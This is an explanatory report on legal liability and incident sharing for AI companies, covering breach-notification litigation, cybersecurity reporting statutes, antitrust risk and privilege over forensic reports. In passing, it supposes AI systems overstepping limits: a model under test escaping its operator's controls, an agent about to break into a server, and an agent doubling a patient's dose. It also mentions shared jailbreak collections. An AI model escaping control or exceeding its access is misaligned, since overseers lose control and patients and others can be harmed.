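Suppose an AI company could pay $2 million to prevent a failure that would cause $100 million of harm. Its engineers have never seen the failure and put the chance at 1%. The expected harm is $1 million, less than the cost of the fix, so the company is not negligent if it leaves the fault alone. It then joins a sharing scheme and learns that one of 20 companies running similar systems has had this failure. If that is a fair guide, the chance is 5% and the expected harm is $5 million, so the company now has to pay for the fix. It would have to do so at any chance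 above 2%, because the expected harm would then exceed the cost.

The calculation assumes that the fix always works. If it prevented only a third of these failures, it would avoid about $1.7 million of expected harm at the 5% rate, and the formula would not require the fix.

One failure among 20 companies is also weak evidence of the true failure rate, which could plausibly be well below 1% or above 20%. Many sharing schemes would not even show that there were 20 companies, because they collect failures without counting the systems that ran safely. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation more because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. Without a comparable figure for AI systems, a fault reported ten times might be common, or the product might just have many users.

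Juries seldom do this calculation. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a memo that weighs injuries against the cost of a repair can anger jurors, as Ford found. But the formula explains why receiving reports carries legal risk. A company that receives a warning and does nothing is in a weaker legal position than before, because it can no longer say that harm seemed unlikely.

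A company does not have to act on every warning it receives. It could be taking reasonable care if it tests its own system, finds that the reported fault is absent, and keeps the results. The same could be true if it finds the fault, but the fault is so unlikely to hurt anyone that a fix would cost far more than the expected harm. Records of these decisions protect the company, but it needs enough staff to make the decisions. If a small company subscribes to hundreds of reports a month and reads only a tenth of them, the unread reports add to the evidence against it.

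Refusing to read incident reports gives a company limited protection. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a suit by an insulation worker with asbestos disease, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to keep up with new discoveries. A company could therefore be responsible for knowing what was in a public incident database whether or not it looked. An outsider could not have known what members of a confidential exchange told one another, so joining one can raise a company's duty in a way that joining a public database may not.

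### State laws that turn diligence into a defence

Companies can't be sure that a jury will find their precautions reasonable, and some states have tried to give them more certainty. The first law of this kind for cybersecurity was Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, according to LexisNexis' *Ohio law provides legal safe harbor for compliant cybersecurity programs*. The Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354* gives qualifying companies an affirmative defence to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. This defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves it, but the company must prove that it meets the conditions. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.02* requires the company to create, maintain and comply with a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised industry framework.

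Utah and Iowa have since adopted similar defences. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages, as does a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. None of these laws requires a company to have shared an incident with anyone to be protected from claims about poor security. But a company loses Utah's defence if it had actual notice of a threat, did not act on it within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to act on shared reports, but it could also discourage them from receiving any.

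Texas has extended the idea to AI. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) is part of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, and took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. A defendant is not liable under it if it discovers its own violation in any of these ways:

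- through feedback from a developer, a business using the system or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- through testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
- through an internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

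Another company's incident report might count as feedback, so taking part in a sharing scheme could help a company qualify for the defence. But as written, the defence does not require the company to report the violation to anyone, or even to fix it.

Telling the state matters only at a later stage. Before suing, the attorney general must give a company written notice and 60 days to cure the violation. The company avoids the suit if it cures the violation within that time and sends a written statement describing the cure, with supporting documents and the changes to its internal policies. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

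TRAIGA also presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. Neither that presumption nor the defence would help Calder against Ms Reyes. Only the attorney general and, in some cases, state licensing agencies can enforce the act, and its protections apply to their actions, not to an injured person's negligence claim. Calder also probably did not violate the act, because it never intended to double anyone's dose.

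### What frontier developers share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum runs the best-documented exchange of information among AI developers about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of "jailbreaks" (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). They have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on biological and cyber requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

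Such sharing could be good evidence of care if someone used a jailbreak to cause harm and the developer had already fixed every version its competitors had told it about. It would not help with most failures that injure individual users. An error in reading prescriptions, for example, does not fit any of the three categories.

A member might also have trouble using the evidence. Members exchange this information in confidence, and the Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses does not include defending a lawsuit. To show a jury what it learned from a competitor, a developer might need that competitor's consent, or a court order to keep the details secret. A plaintiff, however, can demand the material in discovery from any member that received it.

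The Forum hopes to extend the exchange to other companies, starting with other frontier developers. Its six current members are all large companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. It would therefore be hard to argue that sharing through the Forum is already the custom of the whole AI industry.

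### The antitrust risk

Companies that share incidents to help prove reasonable care may expose themselves to antitrust liability. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", examining the effects on competition in each case. They treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output much more harshly. A technical description of a jailbreak is unlikely to create antitrust liability by itself, but the risk grows if the report also gives prices or release dates, or if the companies agree to hold back their products in response.

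A lawsuit filed in September 2026 concerns an alleged agreement of that sort. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they allege an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable.

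The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, though the case is not about sharing incidents. These statements included Amodei's remark that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, and Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. That suggests a practical rule that companies should exchange the facts about a failure but decide separately what to do about it.

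Fear of antitrust law has already limited what companies discuss. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to Congress about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect it and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security published his remarks in an article by people who had helped develop a bill on the subject. According to the article, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

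Other lawyers think existing law already allows enough cooperation on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The question was about joint slowdowns, which carry far more antitrust risk than exchanging reports of failures.

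Agency guidance would not stop a private suit like *Buist*, and the procedures for getting an opinion on a specific plan often take months. Congress exempted the sharing of cyber-threat information from antitrust law in 2015, but Just Security argues that this does not cover the newer risks from AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would add an exemption for sharing information about serious AI security risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, major disruption of critical infrastructure and systems that evade human control. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes, and it would need internal controls on how it used the information it received. The exemption would not cover exchanges of price or cost information.

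The bill would also protect companies that jointly delay releasing AI if they notified the Justice Department first, an idea the administration has resisted. The Federal Trade Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The bill would change only antitrust law, so it would not protect a shared report in an injured person's lawsuit.

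## Do data-breach notices lead to lawsuits?

Companies in the United States have had to disclose data breaches for more than twenty years, and researchers and law firms have counted the lawsuits that followed. Nobody has comparable figures for AI incidents, so breaches are the best available evidence on what happens when the law requires companies to disclose a failure.

### What triggers a notice

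California's breach notification law, the first in the country, took effect in July 2003. A business must notify state residents if an unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number, or if the business reasonably believes this has happened. It must do so even if its security was good and nobody has lost money. The other states later passed similar laws, with Alabama the last in 2018.

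Kesari points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that state laws differ on whether companies must also tell regulators and credit monitoring agencies, who can enforce the laws, and how likely harm must be before the duty applies. Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. Some states allow 45 or 60 days, and others only forbid unreasonable delay. The median time from discovery to notification was 59 days in BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 1,250 incidents that the law firm handled in 2025.

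The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has separate rules for notifying regulators and victims of a breach. Under Article 33, an organisation that controls personal data must notify the national data protection authority, if feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Under Article 34, the organisation must tell the affected people without undue delay, but only if the risk to them is high. A European regulator can therefore learn of breaches that the victims never hear about. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

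### From a notice to a class action

Most victims of a breach lose too little to justify suing on their own. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and their lawyers usually take a share of what the group recovers. To start one, the lawyers need a client whose data was in the breach, some facts about what happened and an idea of how many people it affected.

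California requires a breach notice to describe the incident in general terms, list the types of data involved and give the date of the breach if the company knows it. A company that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send a sample notice to the state attorney general, who publishes it. A law firm can then advertise for clients among the people who received the notice.

BakerHostetler, which defends companies in these cases, reports that plaintiffs' firms watch the websites of attorneys general and a federal list of health-data breaches known as the "wall of shame". They look for companies with large revenues, because these tend to have more customers and so larger classes. Only 4% of BakerHostetler's matters with fewer than 1,000 notified people led to a lawsuit, and most of those involved companies with revenue above $5 billion.

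The number of people affected matters especially in California, where residents can claim $107 to $799 each, without proving any loss, if poor security led to the theft of certain data. When a company discloses that it has notified 10,000 Californians, law firms can therefore work out that a successful claim could be worth at least $1.07 million.

The law firm BakerHostetler has seen lawyers sue before the company sends any breach notices, because the first to file have a better chance of leading the case once a judge combines the competing suits. Some of these early plaintiffs dropped their claims when it turned out that the breach did not include their data. Hackers can also make a breach public, since ransomware groups often name their victims online to pressure them. In those cases, the notice adds detail to what is already known.

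### Suits that fail for lack of harm

Federal courts can hear a claim only if the plaintiff has "standing", which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a class action with 8,185 members. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had used software that compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and it wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches. The Court held that 1,853 class members had standing because TransUnion had sent the false alerts about them to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not recover damages, because the alerts about them had stayed in TransUnion's files and a risk of future harm was not enough by itself.

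Many breach victims are in a similar position because a thief has their data but has not yet used it. Lower courts have still let a good number of these cases continue. According to BakerHostetler, a growing number of trial courts weigh three factors that appeals courts have set out: whether the breach was a targeted attack, whether anyone has misused some of the stolen data, and whether the data is sensitive enough to make identity theft likely. A notice that mentions a criminal intrusion and stolen Social Security numbers gives plaintiffs much of the evidence they need on the first and third factors.

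A case can also fail for lack of standing much later. In a suit over a breach at the parent company of the restaurant chain Chili's, a federal appeals court found that two of the three named plaintiffs could not trace their losses to the breach. The trial court then refused to let the case proceed as a class action because it would have had to examine each customer's card charges and lost time separately, and the plaintiffs gave up the case after seven years.

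Defence lawyers disagree about how many suits now survive an early motion to dismiss. BakerHostetler reports that more do, but Maatman and Riley report in *DMCAR Trend #6*, a class action review by the law firm Duane Morris, that courts granted these motions at increasingly high rates in 2025. The standing rule also binds only federal courts, and some state courts will hear claims that a federal court could not hear.

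European claimants do not face the same obstacle, because the GDPR allows compensation for non-material damage. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear that personal data will be misused can qualify. The claimant must still prove that the fear is real and well founded.

### The share of breaches that end in court

The standard study of American breach litigation is *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), by Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti. It uses the court dockets of more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010 to compare breaches that led to suits with publicly reported breaches that did not. Only 3.7% of the reported breaches led to a federal lawsuit.

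In their regression analysis, the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times greater if people had suffered financial harm and six times lower if the company offered free credit monitoring, a service that alerts people to suspicious activity in their names. For a breach that would otherwise have had a 3.7% chance of leading to a suit, those ratios imply a chance of about 12% with financial harm and about 0.6% with free monitoring. Companies that were sued settled 30% more often if the plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or the court had certified a class.

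Companies have taken the most interest in the credit-monitoring result because they can choose to offer the service. A plausible explanation for the result is that plaintiffs often claim the cost of monitoring as damages, and the offer removes that cost. But the study did not assign the offer at random. Companies that paid for monitoring may also have written better letters or had better lawyers, and those differences could account for some of the gap.

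More recent figures are higher. Of the incidents BakerHostetler handled in 2025, 482 required a notice, and 68 of those (14%) led to at least one lawsuit. The rate a year earlier was 9%, according to Milburn (2026), in *BakerHostetler's 12th annual Data Security Incident Report highlights cyber challenges in 2025*. The rise from 3.7% to 14% probably overstates the change, because BakerHostetler counted only its own clients, and a company that hires a national law firm after a breach is more likely than most to expect a lawsuit.

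Counts of lawsuits point the same way:

- Maatman and Riley counted about 1,822 class actions in 2025, more than 18% above the previous year and more than three times as many as in 2022. They describe these as both "data privacy" and "data breach" cases, so the total may include some privacy suits in which nobody stole anything.
- Masarek and Hopkins (2026), in *Class Action Litigation Report 2026*, found that consumer protection class actions in federal courts rose from 5,115 in 2024 to 7,650 in 2025. They attribute the growth since 2022 mainly to data breaches.

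The number of notices has not kept rising with the lawsuits. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found 1,969 separate breaches in official filings for the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year earlier. Dividing the lawsuits by the breaches would not give the share of breaches that lead to lawsuits, because a large breach can lead to dozens of suits and most breaches lead to none.

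Shareholder suits after a breach are still rare. BakerHostetler found that 37 public companies made filings in 2024 and 2025 under the federal rule on material cybersecurity incidents, and that three of them were facing securities or similar claims.

These figures do not show how many suits the notices caused, because all the studies start from breaches that became known. A fair test would compare them with similar breaches that stayed secret. Victims who never learn of a breach can hardly sue over it, so the notices must cause some of the litigation. But a company cannot count on keeping a breach secret, and hiding one can lead to worse trouble. In Uber's case, a jury convicted the company's former security chief over the concealment of a 2016 hack.

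### Whether the notices prevent harm

Breach-notification laws are supposed to work partly through lawsuits. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes how having to disclose breaches should push companies to improve their security, because they fear losing customers and facing tort liability. Consumers who are notified can also protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit. If all this works, states with these laws should have less identity theft.

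In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) studied identity theft reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in a state that had just adopted one with the change in states that had not. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%, as the security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

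A 6.1% reduction is worth having, but it is smaller than legislators hoped for. The true effect could be larger, because breach letters may lead people to notice and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, making the laws look less effective. It could also be smaller, because the states that passed these laws early may have been fighting identity theft in other ways too. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* concludes that the question is "far from settled".

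### The fight over forensic reports

Breach notices are short, so plaintiffs whose cases survive a motion to dismiss usually ask for the report of the outside experts who investigated the breach. Companies have tried to keep these reports confidential under attorney-client privilege or work-product protection by having a law firm hire the experts, and some early rulings accepted this. Since 2020, contrary rulings, particularly from three federal trial courts, have alarmed lawyers who handle breaches.

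In 2019 Capital One discovered that a hacker had taken the data of about 100 million customers. The next day the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report set out a timeline, the controls that had failed and recommended repairs. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing. The bank already had Mandiant on retainer before the breach, had paid for the work from a "business critical" budget, and had shared the report with technical staff and regulators as well as lawyers. The court concluded that Capital One would have commissioned much the same report even if nobody had threatened to sue.

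The law firm Clark Hill was hacked, and a client, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, sued it after his confidential information appeared online. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, one for business purposes and one for its lawyers. In 2021 a court in Washington, D.C., found no evidence that the business investigation had produced anything. It ordered the firm to hand over the lawyers' report, which Clark Hill had also shared with its IT staff and the FBI. In the court's view, the firm had hired its consultant for expertise in cybersecurity, not legal advice (Alston & Bird, 2021).

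Rutter's, a Pennsylvania chain of convenience stores, hired investigators through its lawyers to find out whether thieves had taken customers' card details. In 2021, a federal court ordered the company to produce the investigators' report, reasoning that Rutter's could not have prepared it for a lawsuit when it did not yet know whether there had been a breach.

Companies still win some of these disputes. Target kept its lawyers' investigation confidential in 2015 because a separate team was conducting a real investigation for the business. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) recommends this approach. It also advises companies to pay the investigators from the legal budget, show the report to few people and leave repairs out of the investigators' assignment. Some of this advice evidently comes from the firm's own defeat in the Capital One case. Security experts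 recommend hiring investigators before a breach so that they already know the company's systems, but Debevoise admits that courts may then treat their report as an ordinary business document.

### What investigators no longer write down

Advice like this can make an investigation less useful. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher took notes instead of recording, because early discussions showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or lead them to withdraw. The researchers then sent a summary of their findings to all interviewees and asked for corrections.

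All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell the investigators not to write one. One lawyer commissioned written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most a quarter afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because a report would have to "document all the screw ups".

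If investigators do write a report, lawyers edit it heavily. One lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. Another described keeping a list of nine recommended repairs out of a report, in case the client made only three and one of the other six would have stopped the next breach. Several said they were least likely to want a report if the client's security had been very poor, so companies have the poorest records of the incidents they could learn the most from.

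Many of the lawyers thought an oral briefing could replace the written recommendations. The investigators mostly disagreed. They said lawyers garbled technical advice when they passed it on, staff who had heard the briefing later left, and IT managers found it harder to get money for repairs without a document to show their superiors. Lawyers also often refused to give anything in writing to insurers, regulators or the police because they feared losing the privilege.

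Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it. They did not interview companies' general counsel, who might have described a different balance between legal risk and repair. But they covered outside specialists well. Among firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers, they interviewed lawyers from 70% of the law firms and investigators from 65% of the security companies.

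The interviews support the Ninth Circuit's guess in *Dowling* that discovery would affect accident investigations more than routine safety reviews. Fear of discovery greatly changed what companies wrote after a breach, but Schwarcz and colleagues found little evidence that it affected their security work beforehand.

Breach notification laws contribute to the problem by requiring little detail. A company can send a letter that meets every legal requirement without revealing the cause of the breach, so its lawyers still have a good deal of information to protect. European companies have less freedom to do this because Article 33 of the GDPR requires them to document the facts of every breach, its effects and their response, and to show the record to the regulator. One lawyer in the study dealt with such rules by preparing a separate document for regulators.

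### How far the comparison holds for AI

A company that loses a customer database usually has a list of the people affected, but many AI incidents produce no such list. If a model under test escapes its operator's controls and harms nobody, law firms that read the public report have no one to represent. The *TransUnion* ruling makes such a suit even harder to bring. Disclosing near misses and internal failures should therefore lead to far fewer immediate lawsuits than breach notices do.

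Incidents with known victims could be worse for the company. Calder can name all fourteen patients whose orders its agent misread. That is too few for a typical class action, since courts often look for at least 40 people, and the mass-produced complaints that follow breach letters would be unlikely. But Ms Reyes went to hospital, so she would easily establish standing. Her injury is easier to trace than a stolen identity, and her claim may be large enough for a lawyer to take by itself. The finding that financial harm multiplied the odds of a suit by 3.5 suggests that physical harm would raise them too, though nobody has measured by how much.

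Breach laws specify which data counts, so a company usually knows when it must send a notice, and law firms can find the notices in a few public lists. AI incidents have no agreed legal definition, so they are harder for lawyers to monitor, which should reduce the number of suits. But a company that discloses more than its competitors will appear to have more failures, and it cannot cite a statute to explain why it disclosed them. That would change if governments adopted the proposals in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents. It calls for mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary database of anonymised reports. Mandatory disclosures could give law firms a new list to watch, but the anonymised reports would be of little use to them.

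Responsibility also differs between data breaches and AI incidents. After most breaches, the company can blame a criminal, and plaintiffs struggle to show that a fraud used data from that breach rather than another. If an AI agent doubles a patient's dose, it helps the victim that no outsider is involved and that the company's logs may show exactly what the agent did. But explaining why the agent did it can be much harder, and a plaintiff who has to prove a specific defect may need expensive experts unless the company has already disclosed the cause.

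Avoiding written reports could do more damage in AI than in cybersecurity. A hacker's route into a network is often familiar, and other companies may have documented it. To understand an AI failure, engineers may need the exact version of the model, its instructions and the results of many trials, because the same input can produce different outputs. An oral briefing cannot preserve this detail. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims. Cyber insurers have in effect discouraged written reports, since the lawyers who depended most on insurers for work were especially likely to tell investigators not to write a final report.

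Finally, AI companies have no standard remedy to offer when they disclose an incident. Credit monitoring is cheap and suits almost anyone whose data was stolen. Calder could offer its patients a free medical check and a refund, but a company whose chatbot had encouraged a user to harm himself would have nothing comparable to offer. If offering credit monitoring caused part of the sixfold difference in the odds of a suit, AI companies will find it harder to get the same protection.

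## How does cybersecurity law protect companies that report?

Breach-notification laws require companies to disclose a failure but give them little protection. Some other cybersecurity laws do protect companies that report, because governments want to learn of an attack in time to warn other potential targets. Two American statutes, an EU directive and a German rule on data breaches each protect reports in a different way, but none of them excuses the security failure that the report describes.

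### The 2015 Act protects sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily share technical information about attacks with each other and with the federal government. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a software vulnerability or a technique for getting around a security control, and "defensive measures", which are ways of detecting or stopping an attack.

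The main protection is immunity for sharing information. Under section 1505, published as the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator "in accordance with" the Act. A similar immunity protects companies for monitoring their own systems for threats, which might otherwise lead to claims under wiretap laws.

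These immunities come with conditions. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows has nothing to do with the threat. If it sends the indicator to the federal government electronically, it generally has to use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security. A company that simply emails the FBI may lose the immunity, though it keeps most of the Act's other protections:

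- **Privilege.** Giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive attorney-client privilege or trade secret protection. For this narrow class of information, Congress granted the selective waiver that the courts refused Qwest. The clause does not mention sharing with other companies, so a developer that shows a competitor its lawyers' analysis could still lose the privilege.
- **Regulators.** Federal, state and local agencies may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's "lawful" activities, including through enforcement. That word gives an agency room to argue that it may still use the indicator against unlawful ones. Agencies may also use indicators when they write new cybersecurity rules.
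- **Public records.** Federal and state agencies cannot release indicators in response to public-records requests.
- **Antitrust.** Under U.S. Code section 1503, companies may exchange indicators and help each other investigate threats without breaking antitrust law. The exemption does not extend to price information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The Act does not protect a company from liability for the breach itself. Suppose a hacker steals patient records through a flaw in a hospital's software, and the hospital tells other hospitals about the flaw. The patients cannot sue it for sharing that information, but they can sue it for weak security. They can also demand the hospital's message in discovery and show it to the jury, because the Act does not bar private plaintiffs from using shared information as evidence.

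Two of the Act's clauses address the worry that joining a sharing scheme, or staying out of one, could raise a company's duty of care. One provides that nothing in the Act creates "a duty to warn or act" on an indicator that a company receives. The other, in U.S. Code section 1507, provides that the Act does not make a company liable for choosing not to take part. A company that ignored a warning would cite the first clause and argue that Congress wanted companies to be able to receive indicators without risk. But a plaintiff would rely on ordinary negligence law rather than the Act, and the clause probably does not stop her from using the warning as proof that the company had notice.

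### The Act's lapses and extensions

Press accounts conflict about whether the 2015 Act is still in force. Stan wrote on 8 December 2026 that Congress had let the protections lapse in January. They did lapse then, but Congress has extended them twice since. The full sequence is as follows:

- The Act expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of its original term. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that companies might share less without it.
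- In mid-November 2025, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 without changing its substance, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*.
- It lapsed again at the end of January, as CNAS (2026), a think tank, describes. On 3 February the president signed an extension to 30 September 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, notes that this extension applied retroactively from the first expiry.
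- Section 2011 of a spending bill, H.R. 6500, then replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". The text is in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that the president signed it the next day.

So the Act was in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that House leaders introduced another stopgap spending bill on 8 December that would extend the Act again. The bill would fund the government until 19 March.

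If the Act lapses, it still protects what companies shared beforehand, but not what they share afterwards. Congress may later restore protection retroactively, as it did in February, but a lawyer who has to decide during the lapse whether the company may send a warning cannot be sure that it will.

The Act has wide support, and the administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed until 2035. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. He insists on adding a provision about speech to any long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate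 in 2027.

### The 2022 Act keeps the report out of court

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health care to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

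Because these reports are required, Congress protected them more strongly than it protected voluntary sharing under the 2015 Act. Section 681e of the U.S. Code bars lawsuits over the submission of a required report, but only if the suit is "solely based" on the submission. This immunity does little by itself. It would stop a business partner from suing over confidential information revealed in the report, but few people injured by a cyberattack would want to sue over the report.

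The rule on evidence matters much more. No one may obtain the report in discovery, offer it in evidence or otherwise use it in a proceeding before any court or regulator in the United States. The rule also covers drafts, emails and other records that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. It combines a use bar with the kind of statutory privilege that Calder lacked when it reported its dosing error.

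Suppose an electricity company reports that hackers got in through an unpatched server, and that its managers had twice postponed the patch. Customers who lost power then sue the company. Their lawyer cannot get the report or ask the jury to infer anything from it. But the lawyer can demand the server's maintenance records and the managers' emails, and can ask the managers under oath why they waited. If engineers wrote a timeline to use in repairing the network, the lawyer can get that too, even if the company later copied all of it into the report.

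A company therefore has good reason to write its report to CISA as a separate document. If it writes a single account for CISA, its board and its insurer, it will struggle to show that the account had only one purpose. Capital One had a similar problem with its forensic report.

The 2022 Act also bars federal, state and local agencies from regulating or penalising a company using information they obtained "solely" through its report to CISA. An agency that learns the same facts from a newspaper or its own inspection can act on them. The bar also does not apply if the agency expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. Companies often ask for such arrangements to avoid filing the same report several times, but they could lose some protection if they get them.

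Prosecutors can use reports more freely than regulators can. The government may use them to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident, as well as certain other offences such as computer fraud. Since the report itself cannot be evidence at trial, prosecutors would have to treat it as a lead and prove the facts with other evidence.

Companies that don't report get much less protection. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it can first ask for information, and U.S. Code section 681d gives the answers the same protection as a report. If the company does not answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena. It may then give what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who can use it to punish the company.

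No company has to report under the Act until a final rule from CISA takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in its *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024), missed an October 2025 deadline to finalize it and moved its target to May 2026, which it also seems to have missed. Companies can already report voluntarily, and section 681c extends the protections of section 681e to voluntary reports.

The law also leaves a gap for near misses, because the U.S. Code's definition of a cyber incident excludes events that "imminently, but not actually" put a system or its data at risk. An AI company that stopped an agent just before the agent broke into a server would have nothing to report under the Act, and might not be protected if it reported anyway.

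### The EU rule on notification

The European Union's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, banking and cloud computing. They must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month.

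Under Article 23(1), the "mere act of notification" must not expose the organisation to increased liability. The directive's 2016 predecessor had a similar clause without the words "mere act". The added words make it harder to argue that the clause protects an organisation from anything except the consequences of notifying.

Article 23(1) does not keep the notification out of evidence or stop a claimant from demanding it. It also does not stop an authority from fining the company if the notification shows that its security was too weak. The most important operators can face fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the incident may involve personal data, the cybersecurity authority may have to tell the data protection authority.

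NIS2 treats near misses more favourably than the American law does. Article 30 allows organisations to report them voluntarily, and a voluntary report must not lead to extra obligations for the organisation that sent it. This does not guarantee that nobody will use the report against the organisation.

### Germany's use bar

Germany gives companies stronger protection when they report breaches of personal data. Under its Federal Data Protection Act, the state cannot use a notification required by the GDPR to punish the company or person who sent it without the sender's consent. This rule covers criminal proceedings (section 42(4)) and administrative fines (section 43(4)). Section 43(4) matters most to companies because German law does not hold them criminally liable.

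A German online shop might have to notify the authority that it left a customer database unprotected for six months. The authority could not use that notification to fine the shop for its poor security unless the shop consented. The shop might consent if it wanted credit for reporting promptly, since the GDPR requires authorities to consider how they learned of a violation when they set a fine.

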